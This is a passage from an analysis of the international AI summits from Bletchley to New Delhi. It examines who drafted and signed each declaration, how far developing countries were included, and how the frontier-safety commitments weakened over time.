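Eighteen countries that had agreed to the declaration the day before took no part in this session. They were all ten developing countries and Chile, Ireland, Israel, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions because "like-minded countries" would be working together in them. MR Online, a left-wing American site, quotes him in a critical commentary. An opinion piece in the South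 China Morning Post says Chinese officials were at Bletchley Park on both days but were not invited to a meeting on AI's safety and security risks.

Britain published the result as a chair's statement. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments recognise their growing role in making sure that outside experts test frontier models "developed within their countries", before and after release. They plan to invest in public testing capacity, work towards shared methods and standards, and share test results with other countries where a model will be used. Britain had just launched its AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests models.

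The plan to share results concerns developing countries most. Suppose an American laboratory releases a model in Marenza, and the American government knows from testing that the model helps attackers break into hospital networks. Under the statement, the American government plans to tell Marenza if it can do so "safely, securely and appropriately", and it decides whether it can. No developing country was present to ask for a warning by default. The participants did say they would look to support testing capabilities "with developing country partners", as appropriate.

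Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

### Three texts from Seoul

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak chaired an online session for leaders, and on the second their ministers chaired a meeting of a larger group. The drafting record is not public, so it is unclear how the two hosts divided the writing, how long the talks took, or when the other governments first saw the texts.

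The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) came out of the online session. Its signatories were the same ten countries and the EU that had met on the second day at Bletchley. Leaders again left out China and every developing country. They recognise that "all states will be affected" by AI and say they will "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in conversations about governing it, but they do not promise anyone a part in writing the next declaration.

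Ministers of 27 countries and the EU agreed a second statement the next day. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces it with the names. Brazil, China and Ireland were listed in the Bletchley Declaration but not in this statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new. The 27 included nine developing countries: India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye and Ukraine. The statement gives no reason for China's absence. China had launched its own AI governance initiative in October 2023, so it had another way to present its views.

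The third text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came from companies. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists sixteen that agreed to it: nine American, two each from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one each from Canada, China and France. The Chinese company was Zhipu.ai, though the Chinese government signed nothing at the summit. Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty (MLex, 2025).

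| Text | Who agreed it | Developing countries | Most definite undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 10 | Support an international research network on frontier AI safety |
| Bletchley testing statement, 2 November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and 10 companies | 0 | Build public testing capacity and share results |
| Seoul Declaration and annex, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 0 | Develop a network for the science of AI safety |
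| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May 2024 | 16 companies | Does not apply | Publish a safety framework before the Paris summit |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | 9 | Identify thresholds for severe risk, with proposals before Paris |

The company text is the most exact of the five. Each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and check how close its models came to them. If it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". But the commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds. At least twelve developers have since published such frameworks, and legislators have begun to refer to them.

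That text gives a role to only some governments. Companies are to define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate, and to share with those actors the details they cannot publish. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy, defines a home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. The US government is therefore the home government of nine companies. No company has its headquarters in Kenya, so the Kenyan government has a role only if a company chooses to count it as a trusted actor, however many Kenyans use the models.

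The two hosts also measured inclusion by where companies had their headquarters. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, welcomed "better representation across the globe", and the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the regions in its title. The title omits Africa and Latin America because no company based there had signed. Lee Jong Ho, the Korean science minister, said that no country or company could ensure AI safety alone, which was the hosts' main argument for bringing companies in.

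Critics asked why the promises were still voluntary. Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the government replied that the agreements in Seoul "speak for themselves". In the hosts' press release, Yoshua Bengio praised the commitments and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

### What the second host changed

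Korea's influence is easiest to see in the title and headings of the Seoul statements. Britain had built the first summit around safety. In his opening remarks at Seoul, Yoon proposed safety, innovation and inclusiveness as three values for AI, according to MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024). All three are in the declaration's title, and ministers used them as headings in their statement. Ramage (2024), in *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*, calls Korea an important facilitator.

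Under "inclusivity", ministers promised work on AI education, joint research and the training of talent in developing countries. They also encouraged those countries to participate in "joint efforts and discussions", but the discussions were to be about the UN's development goals and other global common interests. The safety section contains no similar invitation. The Seoul statement therefore gave developing countries more space than the Bletchley one, but in the section where they would expect to be mentioned.

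Co-hosting did not bring a developing country into the leaders' group, since the new co-host, Korea, had already been in the small session at Bletchley. Two Korean companies that had not been in the ten-company session in Britain, Naver and Samsung, did join the commitments, and a Korean host was well placed to ask them.

### Did the small groups promise more because they were small?

Defenders of a short guest list can argue that fewer governments have fewer objections, so they can agree on something definite. At Bletchley, 28 countries expressed concern on the first day, and ten planned to test models on the second.

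The Seoul Declaration is less definite than the testing statement, although the same ten countries and the EU agreed both, which suggests that the group's small size doesn't explain how definite the testing statement was. In the declaration, the leaders "support" existing institutes, "call for" cooperation and "advocate for" policies. The strongest sentence in the annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), expresses a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". One day later, 27 countries planned to identify the thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks, and gave themselves until the Paris summit to develop proposals. Computer Weekly's headline, *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, was about the larger group's text.

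This doesn't show that larger groups do better. Leaders who meet online for one session tend to leave details to ministers, and the ministers hedged their deadline by calling it an "ambition". But the presence of nine developing countries did not keep the thresholds plan out of the text, and all nine agreed to it.

It is also unclear whether the wider group at Bletchley weakened the language. If guests such as China or Brazil had forced Britain to drop "dangerous", the small group could have restored it on the second day. Instead, its statement also refers to "potentially harmful capabilities". The drafters may have copied the words from the day before, but they evidently did not care enough to change them.

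A better explanation for the testing statement is that some participants had something to commit. OpenAI and Google could offer models for testing, and Britain could offer an institute with staff. Nobody was developing frontier models in Kenya, so its government could hardly have promised to see that such models were tested. The company commitments also fit this explanation. They are the most exact text, and they have more signatories than any other text that no developing-country government signed. Every signatory could carry out its part without asking anyone else.

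However, the commitments participants could make do not explain who got in. Only three of the ten countries in the Bletchley session (the United States, Britain and France) were home to a company in the room, while others, such as Italy, Australia and Singapore, had none there. China was not in the session, although Alibaba and Tencent were on Britain's guest list. The United Arab Emirates was not in the leaders' group in Seoul, although two Emirati companies signed the commitments. Dowden's phrase about like-minded countries is a much better fit for the list, which consists of the G7, the EU and three of their close partners.

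So Britain could have added a few countries that only use frontier models, such as Kenya, without losing the promises of those that build them, including the United States and Britain. Adding China might have been harder, because governments and companies would have been discussing national security tests in front of a rival. Nobody outside the room can know whether they would have said less.

### Kenya in the network of institutes

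Kenya signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement but was in neither of the leaders' sessions. It still became a founding member, and the only African member, of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Germany and Italy, whose leaders had endorsed the annex that proposed the network, did not join separately from the EU.

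Kenya joined the group by a different route from a country that signs a summit text. The leaders in Seoul had written "key partners" and set no conditions for joining, so the group could admit a government that had not taken part in the talks. Kenya had no say in the annex, but it joined before the members had worked out most of their methods. According to the annex, members might share information about models, monitor safety incidents and build tests together.

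Developing shared testing methods is technical work that a small team can influence. Ministers agreed in Seoul that these methods should take account of cultural and linguistic diversity. A safeguard that stops a model from giving dangerous instructions in English may fail in Swahili, and Kenyan testers are more likely than Canadian ones to discover this. If the shared methods include a test the Kenyan team developed, developers elsewhere may use it.

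Only Kenya holds the seat. South Africa and the DR Congo benefit only if Kenya chooses to consult them. The seat also gives Kenya no right to see the draft of a summit statement, so it still depends on the next host to share one.

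## Paris, February 2025, a broader statement without the United States and the United Kingdom

France, the next host, opened its preparations to hundreds of people and made India co-chair of the summit. Participants from over 100 countries came to Paris for the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its statement was signed by 58 countries, about twice as many as had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. The statement contains hardly anything about frontier AI. The drafts and dates suggest that it lacks safety content because France had chosen a different subject, rather than because more countries were invited.

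### How France widened the preparations

More than 800 people from governments, companies, research and NGOs met regularly in contact groups from the summer of 2024, according to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* (2025). A steering committee brought together some 30 countries and international institutions. The work had five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Frontier risk, which had been the whole subject at Bletchley, was now part of the trust theme.

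The governance group was made up of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. It met for seven months under two co-chairs, Abhishek Singh of India's technology ministry and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier explain that they wanted to find points of consensus and map the fields and needs of AI governance, including safety frameworks. They issued the statement as co-chairs, much as Britain had issued a chair's summary at Bletchley.

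These arrangements gave many governments a way to be consulted, but France's description of the groups does not show that members could amend the leaders' statement. Consultation may still have had some effect. Nick Moës, who runs The Future Society, a governance organisation, noted that a planned observatory on AI's energy use matched recommendations his organisation had received in a pre-summit consultation.

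### A nearly finished text by 30 January

It is not public who wrote the first version, or how France and India divided the work. *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025) quotes an early draft with a promise of "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments from earlier summits. In the final text, the signatories only "note" those commitments. The drafters also removed the mention of the work of the network of AI safety institutes.

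Those cuts came early, and the wording was practically settled twelve days before the summit ended. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reproduces a full draft dated 30 January that already has the weaker sentence. That draft differs from the text governments signed only in the number of participants, some footnotes and small matters of style.

The members of the European Union are the best-documented readers of the draft. The Austrian Parliament's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) links the file to a working party meeting on 31 January. On 5 February the members began a written vote on whether the European Commission could endorse the statement for the Union. After two extensions, the vote ended on 6 February with all members in favour, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure*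 (2025). The vote doesn't show that any of them wrote part of the statement.

The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the version that EU delegations received on 7 February, includes the words "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance." In both the leaked draft and the final text, governments instead "take notes" of discussions in international forums. Someone may have restored the leaked draft's wording at the last minute, or the EU may have circulated an older file. The final statement does not mention the mapping, which 29 states had worked on for seven months.

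It is also not public whether developing countries changed any wording. Hersey (2025) reported in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* that by 4 February the drafts gave prominence to the UN, reduced the role of the OECD and named Kigali, the Rwandan capital, as host of a possible next summit. Many developing countries would have liked those changes because they belong to the UN but not the OECD. But China would have liked them too, and France may have wanted them itself.

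Another apparent change went against developing countries by softening the language on development. The Élysée's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025), from the French president's office, quotes the summit statement as promising "to close all digital divides", but the signed version says "to bridge digital divides". The pledge probably quotes an earlier draft.

### Fifty-eight countries and two organisations

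The first list of signatories, attached to the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 58 country entries but names only 57 countries, because Estonia appears twice. It omits Cambodia and includes 15 organisations, from the United Nations to Hugging Face. The corrected list, published in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) and in the Prime Minister of Canada's copy (2025), adds Cambodia, lists Estonia once, and keeps only two organisations, the European Union and the African Union Commission.

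The corrected list dated 11 February 2025 has 60 signatories, 58 of them countries. The Élysée said that day that more countries might join, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). The next day, AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributed the figure of 61 to the Élysée, but the corrected list includes only 58 countries, whose names can be checked.

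Eighteen of the 58 were developing countries by the World Bank's income classes at the time:

- In Africa, Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa.
- In Asia, Cambodia, China, India, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Thailand.
- In Latin America, Brazil and Mexico.
- In Europe and the Caucasus, Armenia, Serbia and Ukraine.

That is eight more than at Bletchley, but their share of the signatories fell from 36 to 31 per cent. Of the 36 countries that signed in Paris but were not among Bletchley's original 28, most (21) were EU members.

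Six countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration are missing from the list of Paris signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The absence of the last four attracted far less notice, and it is unclear whether they refused to sign.

Of the four governments that asked most clearly in 2026 for a part in writing the rules, only South Africa signed the Paris statement. Barbados is not among the signatories, although its technology minister, Marsha Caddle, gave the keynote at an official side event, according to New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025).

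The signatories took on few obligations. They reaffirmed a commitment to start the UN's dialogue and scientific panel on AI, and recognised the need for better knowledge about AI and jobs. The most practical item is a platform for public-interest AI, meant to support data, computing power and training. A footnote names nine founding members, including four developing countries (India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria). The statement gives no funding figure for the platform. France separately announced a $400 million endowment for Current AI, a foundation that all nine governments backed.

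### Why Washington and London refused

The British government "agreed with much" of the declaration, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. But its spokesman said the text did not provide enough "practical clarity on global governance" or "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". In July, Twycross (2025), a British minister, gave nearly the same explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords and noted that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

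Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said in The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025). Some observers doubted this. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Faisal Lalani, a researcher interviewed by New America, thought Britain probably feared losing American engagement with its AI institutes.

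Britain's stated reason fits the text, which does not specifically address national security. But a footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". Britain had hosted one of those summits and co-hosted the other, so the limit is unlikely to have surprised it.

The American government declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. Vice-President JD Vance's speech comes closest to an explanation. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he told the summit, and said he had come to talk about AI opportunity. He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", though the statement contains very little regulation. The United States had also reportedly raised concerns about the statement's wording, which included references to "sustainable and inclusive AI", according to The Independent's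 *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit*.

If both are taken at their word, the two governments refused for different reasons. A stronger paragraph on security might have persuaded Britain to sign, but it probably would not have satisfied Vance.

### The safety wording beside Bletchley's

The word "risks" appears once in the Paris statement, where the signatories promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". The table compares what governments agreed on the main points. It includes one row on what ministers agreed in Seoul, because the Paris summit was their deadline.

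| Subject | Bletchley 2023 or Seoul 2024 | Paris 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | AI "poses significant risks"; frontier systems could cause "catastrophic harm" | No equivalent |
| Loss of control | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | No equivalent |
| Areas of concern | Cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation | Information integrity |
| Developers | "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing | Signatories "note the voluntary commitments" |
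| Governments' next steps | National policies based on risk; shared scientific research | "a global reflection" that includes safety; work on transparency |
| Thresholds (Seoul) | Identify when risks become severe, with proposals before Paris | No equivalent |
| Developing countries | Signatories "welcome" policies that "could help" build capacity | "need and urgency" to narrow inequalities and assist with capacity |

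The signatories did "commend" the earlier summits for progress on safety, so they did not renounce the earlier texts, which France had also agreed to. But they continued almost none of the earlier summits' work. The clearest loss is the promise on thresholds, for which the Paris statement sets no new date.

Developing countries gained a somewhat firmer sentence on capacity. It still has no sum or deadline.

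### What thinned the text

If having more drafters weakened the statement, a fairly strong draft should have become weaker as more governments commented. The removal of a promise to monitor commitments, some time before 30 January, fits this pattern. But it is not known who removed it, and the number of signatures does not show how many governments edited the text. The governance group had 29 states, about as many as agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. Eight of the ten developing countries that agreed to that declaration also signed in Paris. They had accepted the phrase "catastrophic harm" in 2023, and no public record shows them objecting to it in 2025.

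Hersey reported on 4 February that the drafters had also scaled back ambitions on human rights, job protection and the environment. If developing countries had been trading away frontier safety for their own priorities, the text would likely have been stronger on those priorities. The drafters may have made the cuts because a large group could agree on little, or because the host wanted a text that was easy to agree on.

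There is much more evidence that the host's agenda mattered. France set the five themes in 2024, well before the leaders met, and frontier risk was only part of one of them. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations for Macron, dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and claimed there was "no evidence" for them. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* reports that the organisers left out any follow-up by companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* adds that some participants had to present those frameworks in hotels around Paris. France was therefore unlikely to write much about frontier risk in the host draft.

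India complicates this because, as co-chair, it may have helped choose the agenda. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the summit that some people worried about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but that "no one holds the key to our collective future" except humans themselves. He was more interested in open-source systems and wider access. If India pressed for that emphasis in the draft, a developing country did help move the text away from frontier risk, but it did so through its influence as co-chair, and the number of signatories mattered little.

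The change of government in Washington explains the missing American signature better than it explains the missing safety wording. Donald Trump took office on 20 January, ten days before the date on the leaked draft. Euronews (2025) reports that his administration soon rescinded earlier safety initiatives as obstacles to innovation. But the statement still included gender equality, linguistic diversity and sustainability, which were just as likely to annoy him. If France had cut safety wording to keep his support, it would probably have cut those too.

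The objection to "inclusive" can explain even less of the text. The word appears five times in the Paris statement, counting the title, and six times in the Bletchley Declaration. Joe Biden's administration and Rishi Sunak's government also signed a Seoul declaration with "inclusive" in its title. The word may have made it easier for the new American administration to refuse, but using it did not require removing a paragraph on biological weapons.

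On this evidence, the agenda best explains the weak safety text, and the change of administration in Washington best explains the American refusal to sign. But the agenda and the guest list are connected. Velasco and colleagues warned before the summit that a wider scope could move attention from the developers of advanced AI to a much larger group of technology companies. A summit on jobs and culture also gives more governments a reason to come. France could still have invited the same governments and kept a section on frontier AI, just as the Seoul ministers' statement had separate headings for safety and inclusion. The drafting record is too thin to rule out that other governments would then have disputed that section.

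### The critics and the defenders

Safety researchers had criticized the statement before anyone signed it. Herbie Bradley, who had worked at Britain's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft "says effectively nothing except for platitudes" and contains nothing concrete on research or government testing. He thought signing it would not be in the American administration's interest, and that if the United States refused, Britain should strongly consider refusing too. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called it "a wasted opportunity" to build on Bletchley and Seoul. Another expert wanted governments to declare that they would prepare for companies building AI with human-level general abilities within a few years.

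People who welcomed the wider agenda judged the summit by a different standard. Laura Kupe, who helped to run the side event where Caddle spoke, valued the signatures of South Africa, India, Brazil and Nigeria and hoped such countries would become "key architects" of AI governance. *Moral imperative* (Ndegwa, 2025), a China Daily opinion piece by the head of a Nairobi think tank, based its argument on problems Africans already had. Only 28 per cent of African households had internet access in 2022, against 91 per cent in Europe, and imported facial recognition systems made more errors with darker skin. A summit only about future frontier systems would leave out much that matters to governments with those problems.

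That is a good reason to add subjects to a summit, but not to drop the old one. The Paris statement also did little about the problems Ndegwa described. Claire Fernandez of the digital rights group EDRi did not object to a wide agenda as such, but said the summit "completely ignored" AI's harms to people and the environment. Nicolás Grossman, who directs an index of responsible AI, thought it had missed the chance to address the global inequalities that AI contributes to. Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* welcomed the mention of information integrity but called for concrete measures.

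Lalani was generally encouraged by Paris and said the summit had "made sure to include the Majority World at the table". He wanted future declarations to address those countries' particular problems in more detail and to contain more commitments that they had initiated. To get such commitments into the Paris statement, those countries would have had to propose them before 30 January.

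## New Delhi, February 2026, where a developing country held the pen and about 90 signed

In Paris, the host's choice of subject had affected the statement more than the number of guests had. India, which co-chaired that summit, became the first developing country to host one in the series when it held the next in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. More countries endorsed its declaration than any earlier one, and they included the United States, the United Kingdom and China. The declaration is mostly about access to AI, which many developing countries had been asking for, but no signatory promises to provide any.

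### A text finished nine days before the leaders met

India set up seven working groups, one for each of the "chakras", or pillars, it had chosen for the summit: skills, social empowerment, trust, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. The groups' recommendations fed into a set of charters, frameworks and playbooks, according to the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. The declaration refers to most of these documents. A government could therefore influence one of them through a working group, even as its chair, without helping to draft the declaration.

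India put the declaration forward, according to *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), an account of the summit by the American think tank Brookings. The date India sent out its first draft is not public, and the best evidence on timing again comes from the European Union. In a paper of 15 January, the Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026), the European Commission announced that it planned to join talks on a declaration. Member states received a revised draft, the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), on 10 February. Three days later they received the same text for approval, as the Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026).

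The draft of 10 February matches the final declaration except for small corrections. The final text changes "complimentarily" to "complementarity", fixes "will work to fostering", and removes a gap left for the number of countries. The draft still listed the endorsers as A, B and C. So the leaders who gathered on 19 February, like the ministers at Bletchley Park, had no wording left to negotiate.

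The EU's part in the talks is the best documented, but its proposals are not public. The word "revised" shows that India had changed an earlier version, probably after comments, but it doesn't show whose. A Maltese official could read the draft through the EU nine days before the leaders met. The Gambia and Fiji also signed, but it is unclear whether their officials had the draft that early or could propose changes to it.

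### Why the text came out last

India had planned to publish the declaration on Friday 20 February but delayed it until Saturday to get more signatories. "We are just trying to maximise the number," said Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian IT minister, in eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). He wouldn't say what the declaration contained, and TIME could report little beyond a phrase that the European Commission had quoted in a press release. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the text emerged late on Saturday.

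The drafts support the minister's explanation. The wording had not changed in substance since 10 February, so a last-minute dispute over language cannot have caused the delay.

Reports of the count differ because governments kept signing and because some newspapers counted organisations as countries:

| Date | Signatories | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 20 February | 70 or more | Countries, by the minister's count |
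| Saturday 21 February, before publication | 80 | The United States, the United Kingdom and 78 other countries |
| Saturday 21 February, at publication | 88 | 86 countries and two organisations |
| Soon afterwards | 89 | Bangladesh had joined |
| Later | 91 | Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined |

The first figure comes from ThePrint's *70 nations on board for Delhi declaration, more expected* (2026) and the second from Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit declaration endorsed by US, 79 other countries* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) correctly separates the 86 countries from the two organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a UN agency). The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi (February 18* (2026) lists the 89 names. The South Centre gives 92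 for March but doesn't name the latest addition.

About 118 countries took part in the summit, according to Millennium Post's *AI for All* (2026), so nearly 30 did not sign. Vaishnaw instead compared the count with that of the Paris statement, which he told reporters had only about 60 signatories, according to Rediff's *India AI Impact Summit Declaration Signed* (2026). A host has good reason to wait a day for more names, because the number of signatures is one of the few results a summit can show on its last day.

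### Which developing countries signed

Of the 87 countries on the embassy's list, 39 (45 per cent) are developing countries by the World Bank's income classes, a higher share than at Bletchley (36 per cent) or in Paris (31 per cent). *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*, a commentary by the South African think tank Research ICT Africa, says that 75 per cent of the signatories were from the Global South and 35 per cent from the Global North. These figures add up to 110 per cent, so at least one must be wrong.

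Only twelve African countries signed. South Africa, Nigeria and Djibouti had signed in Paris but are not on the New Delhi list. The African Union Commission and Thailand are not on it either.

More surprisingly, the list includes none of the four governments that asked most clearly in September 2026 for a part in writing the rules: Barbados, South Africa, the DR Congo and Pakistan. Pakistan's poor relations with India likely explain its absence. For the other three, the list doesn't show whether they refused, ran out of time or were never asked.

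### Seven pillars

The declaration has a section for each pillar, and each section refers to one or more initiatives:

| Pillar | Initiative | What signatories do |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "take note" of it |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for copying successful uses of AI | "take note" of it |
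| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a shared store of tools, tests and advice | "recognize" its development |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "take note" of it |
| Access for social empowerment | An unnamed platform for exchanging knowledge | "take note" of its development |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook | "take note" of them |
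| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook | "recognize" that the principles "would guide us"; "take note" of the playbook |

In UN resolutions, "takes note" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. It is weaker than "welcome", which the signatories at Bletchley used about policies to help developing countries. The Indian Express' *India AI Impact Summit* overstated what signatories had signed when it reported that they had agreed to the charter and said they would participate in the platforms. "Voluntary" appears ten times in the text, which is about two pages long, and "non-binding" appears three times.

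The charter comes closest to what developing countries have asked for. Its aims are to promote access to "foundational AI resources", support innovation suited to local needs and strengthen countries' AI industries. In the same section, the signatories recognise the importance of making AI resources affordable and available to all countries. The official in Marenza, who wanted a sentence on shared access to computing power, would have found something close to it here, but she still would not have known which country would share its computers, or when. Research ICT Africa similarly says the declaration as a whole did little to resolve gaps in infrastructure, computing capacity and capital.

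The signatories are just as cautious about open-source software, saying that open-source applications can help AI spread "where appropriate". Long-time contributors to free software and open data supported many of the declaration's goals in Tech Policy Press' *What the India AI Summit Leaders Declaration Means for the Future*, but found no concrete commitments on open source.

The EU endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld support for some of the initiatives, which it thought duplicated UN mechanisms, according to *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy DGA Group. The declaration's weak verbs let the EU take note of those initiatives without supporting them. If the signatories had adopted the initiatives, the EU would have had to object or stay out.

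### The words that disappeared

The New Delhi declaration does not use the terms "safety", "risk", "human rights" or "developing countries". It also omits "inclusive", which the Bletchley and Paris texts use repeatedly.

Some of these words were dropped during drafting. India first proposed an "AI Safety Commons", which became the Trusted AI Commons during the negotiations, according to DGA Group. The working group behind it was called Safe and Trusted AI, but the heading in the declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI". The draft of 10 February already has the new name.

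Something similar may have happened to "inclusion". The South Centre describes an Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI, proposed at the summit as a voluntary, collaborative platform. The declaration mentions a "voluntary and collaborative platform" for social empowerment but does not name it. If this is the same project, the drafters kept it and dropped a title that some government disliked.

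DGA Group says certain provisions "appear to have been softened under external pressure" but doesn't name the source. The United States is the obvious candidate. It had reportedly objected to the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI" in Paris, and neither adjective is in the New Delhi text. It had also removed "safety" from the name of its AI testing institute. This evidence is circumstantial, and other governments may have wanted the same changes.

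The Trusted AI Commons still includes safety work under its new name. *India AI Summit*, by the Indian policy institute CPPR, describes it as an open repository that includes tests, auditing tools and frameworks for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A ministry without its own testing institute could use such tools. The tools had not launched publicly when DGA Group wrote, shortly after the summit.

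The declaration has very little on the dangers of frontier AI. Signatories say that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important", and they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". They don't mention catastrophic harm, loss of control or the thresholds for severe risk that ministers had promised in Seoul. Yoshua Bengio presented a new edition of the international scientific report in New Delhi, but the declaration doesn't refer to it. Participants did discuss biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control that week, mostly at side events, according to DGA Group.

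The statement also doesn't set up any way to check what becomes of the initiatives. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), a commentary from a research unit of the Atlantic Council, notes that the statement omits the UN's new scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Paris signatories had at least reaffirmed their commitment to start both.

A separate text for companies, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, is a little more exact. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, the Indian developer Sarvam AI and others promised to produce evidence from real usage about AI's effects on jobs and skills, and to improve testing across languages and cultures. The second promise would help countries such as Kenya. Unlike the companies in Seoul, however, they did not promise to hold back a dangerous model. They are to report their progress through existing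 channels such as the Hiroshima framework, which the G7 developed and the OECD runs, so the summit's only reporting arrangement came from rich countries' organisations.

### Why the United States and Britain signed this time

Kratsios had told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, but his government still signed the declaration. Brookings suggests that the wording made this possible, because Washington may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation even though it opposes international rules and new institutions. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises" in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (2026). In her view, the American signature showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved".

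These explanations agree on the main point, which is that the text placed no obligations on American companies. The United States was also making other agreements with India, so refusing to sign India's main text would have been awkward. On the Friday the two countries signed a bilateral declaration promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". India also joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains, during the summit.

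Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its reasons for refusing in Paris. The New Delhi declaration is no clearer about global governance than the Paris statement, and it contains only a few general phrases on security. This gives some support to the observers who thought in 2025 that Britain was following the United States, although Britain may also have wanted good relations with India.

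China signed too, though it sent a fairly low-level delegation. DGA Group sees the delegation's low rank as a sign of geopolitical rivalry, but the summit also fell in the week of the Lunar New Year. Endorsing the text required almost nothing of a government, whether or not its senior officials came.

### Half a million visitors and a restricted draft

India opened its summit to far more people than any earlier host. The South Centre reports that over half a million people attended in person. S. Krishnan, the top official at the IT ministry, called this openness a deliberate effort to democratise the summit. Brookings described the result as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

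Visitors could attend hundreds of sessions but could not read the declaration. The EU had marked its copies of the draft for restricted circulation. The Indian Express reported the outline on 18 February, when the wording was already eight days old. India published the text on the Saturday, when the leaders had left or were about to leave. By then, a trade union or human rights group that disliked the paragraph on "industry-led voluntary measures" could criticise it in the newspapers, but it was too late to change the text.

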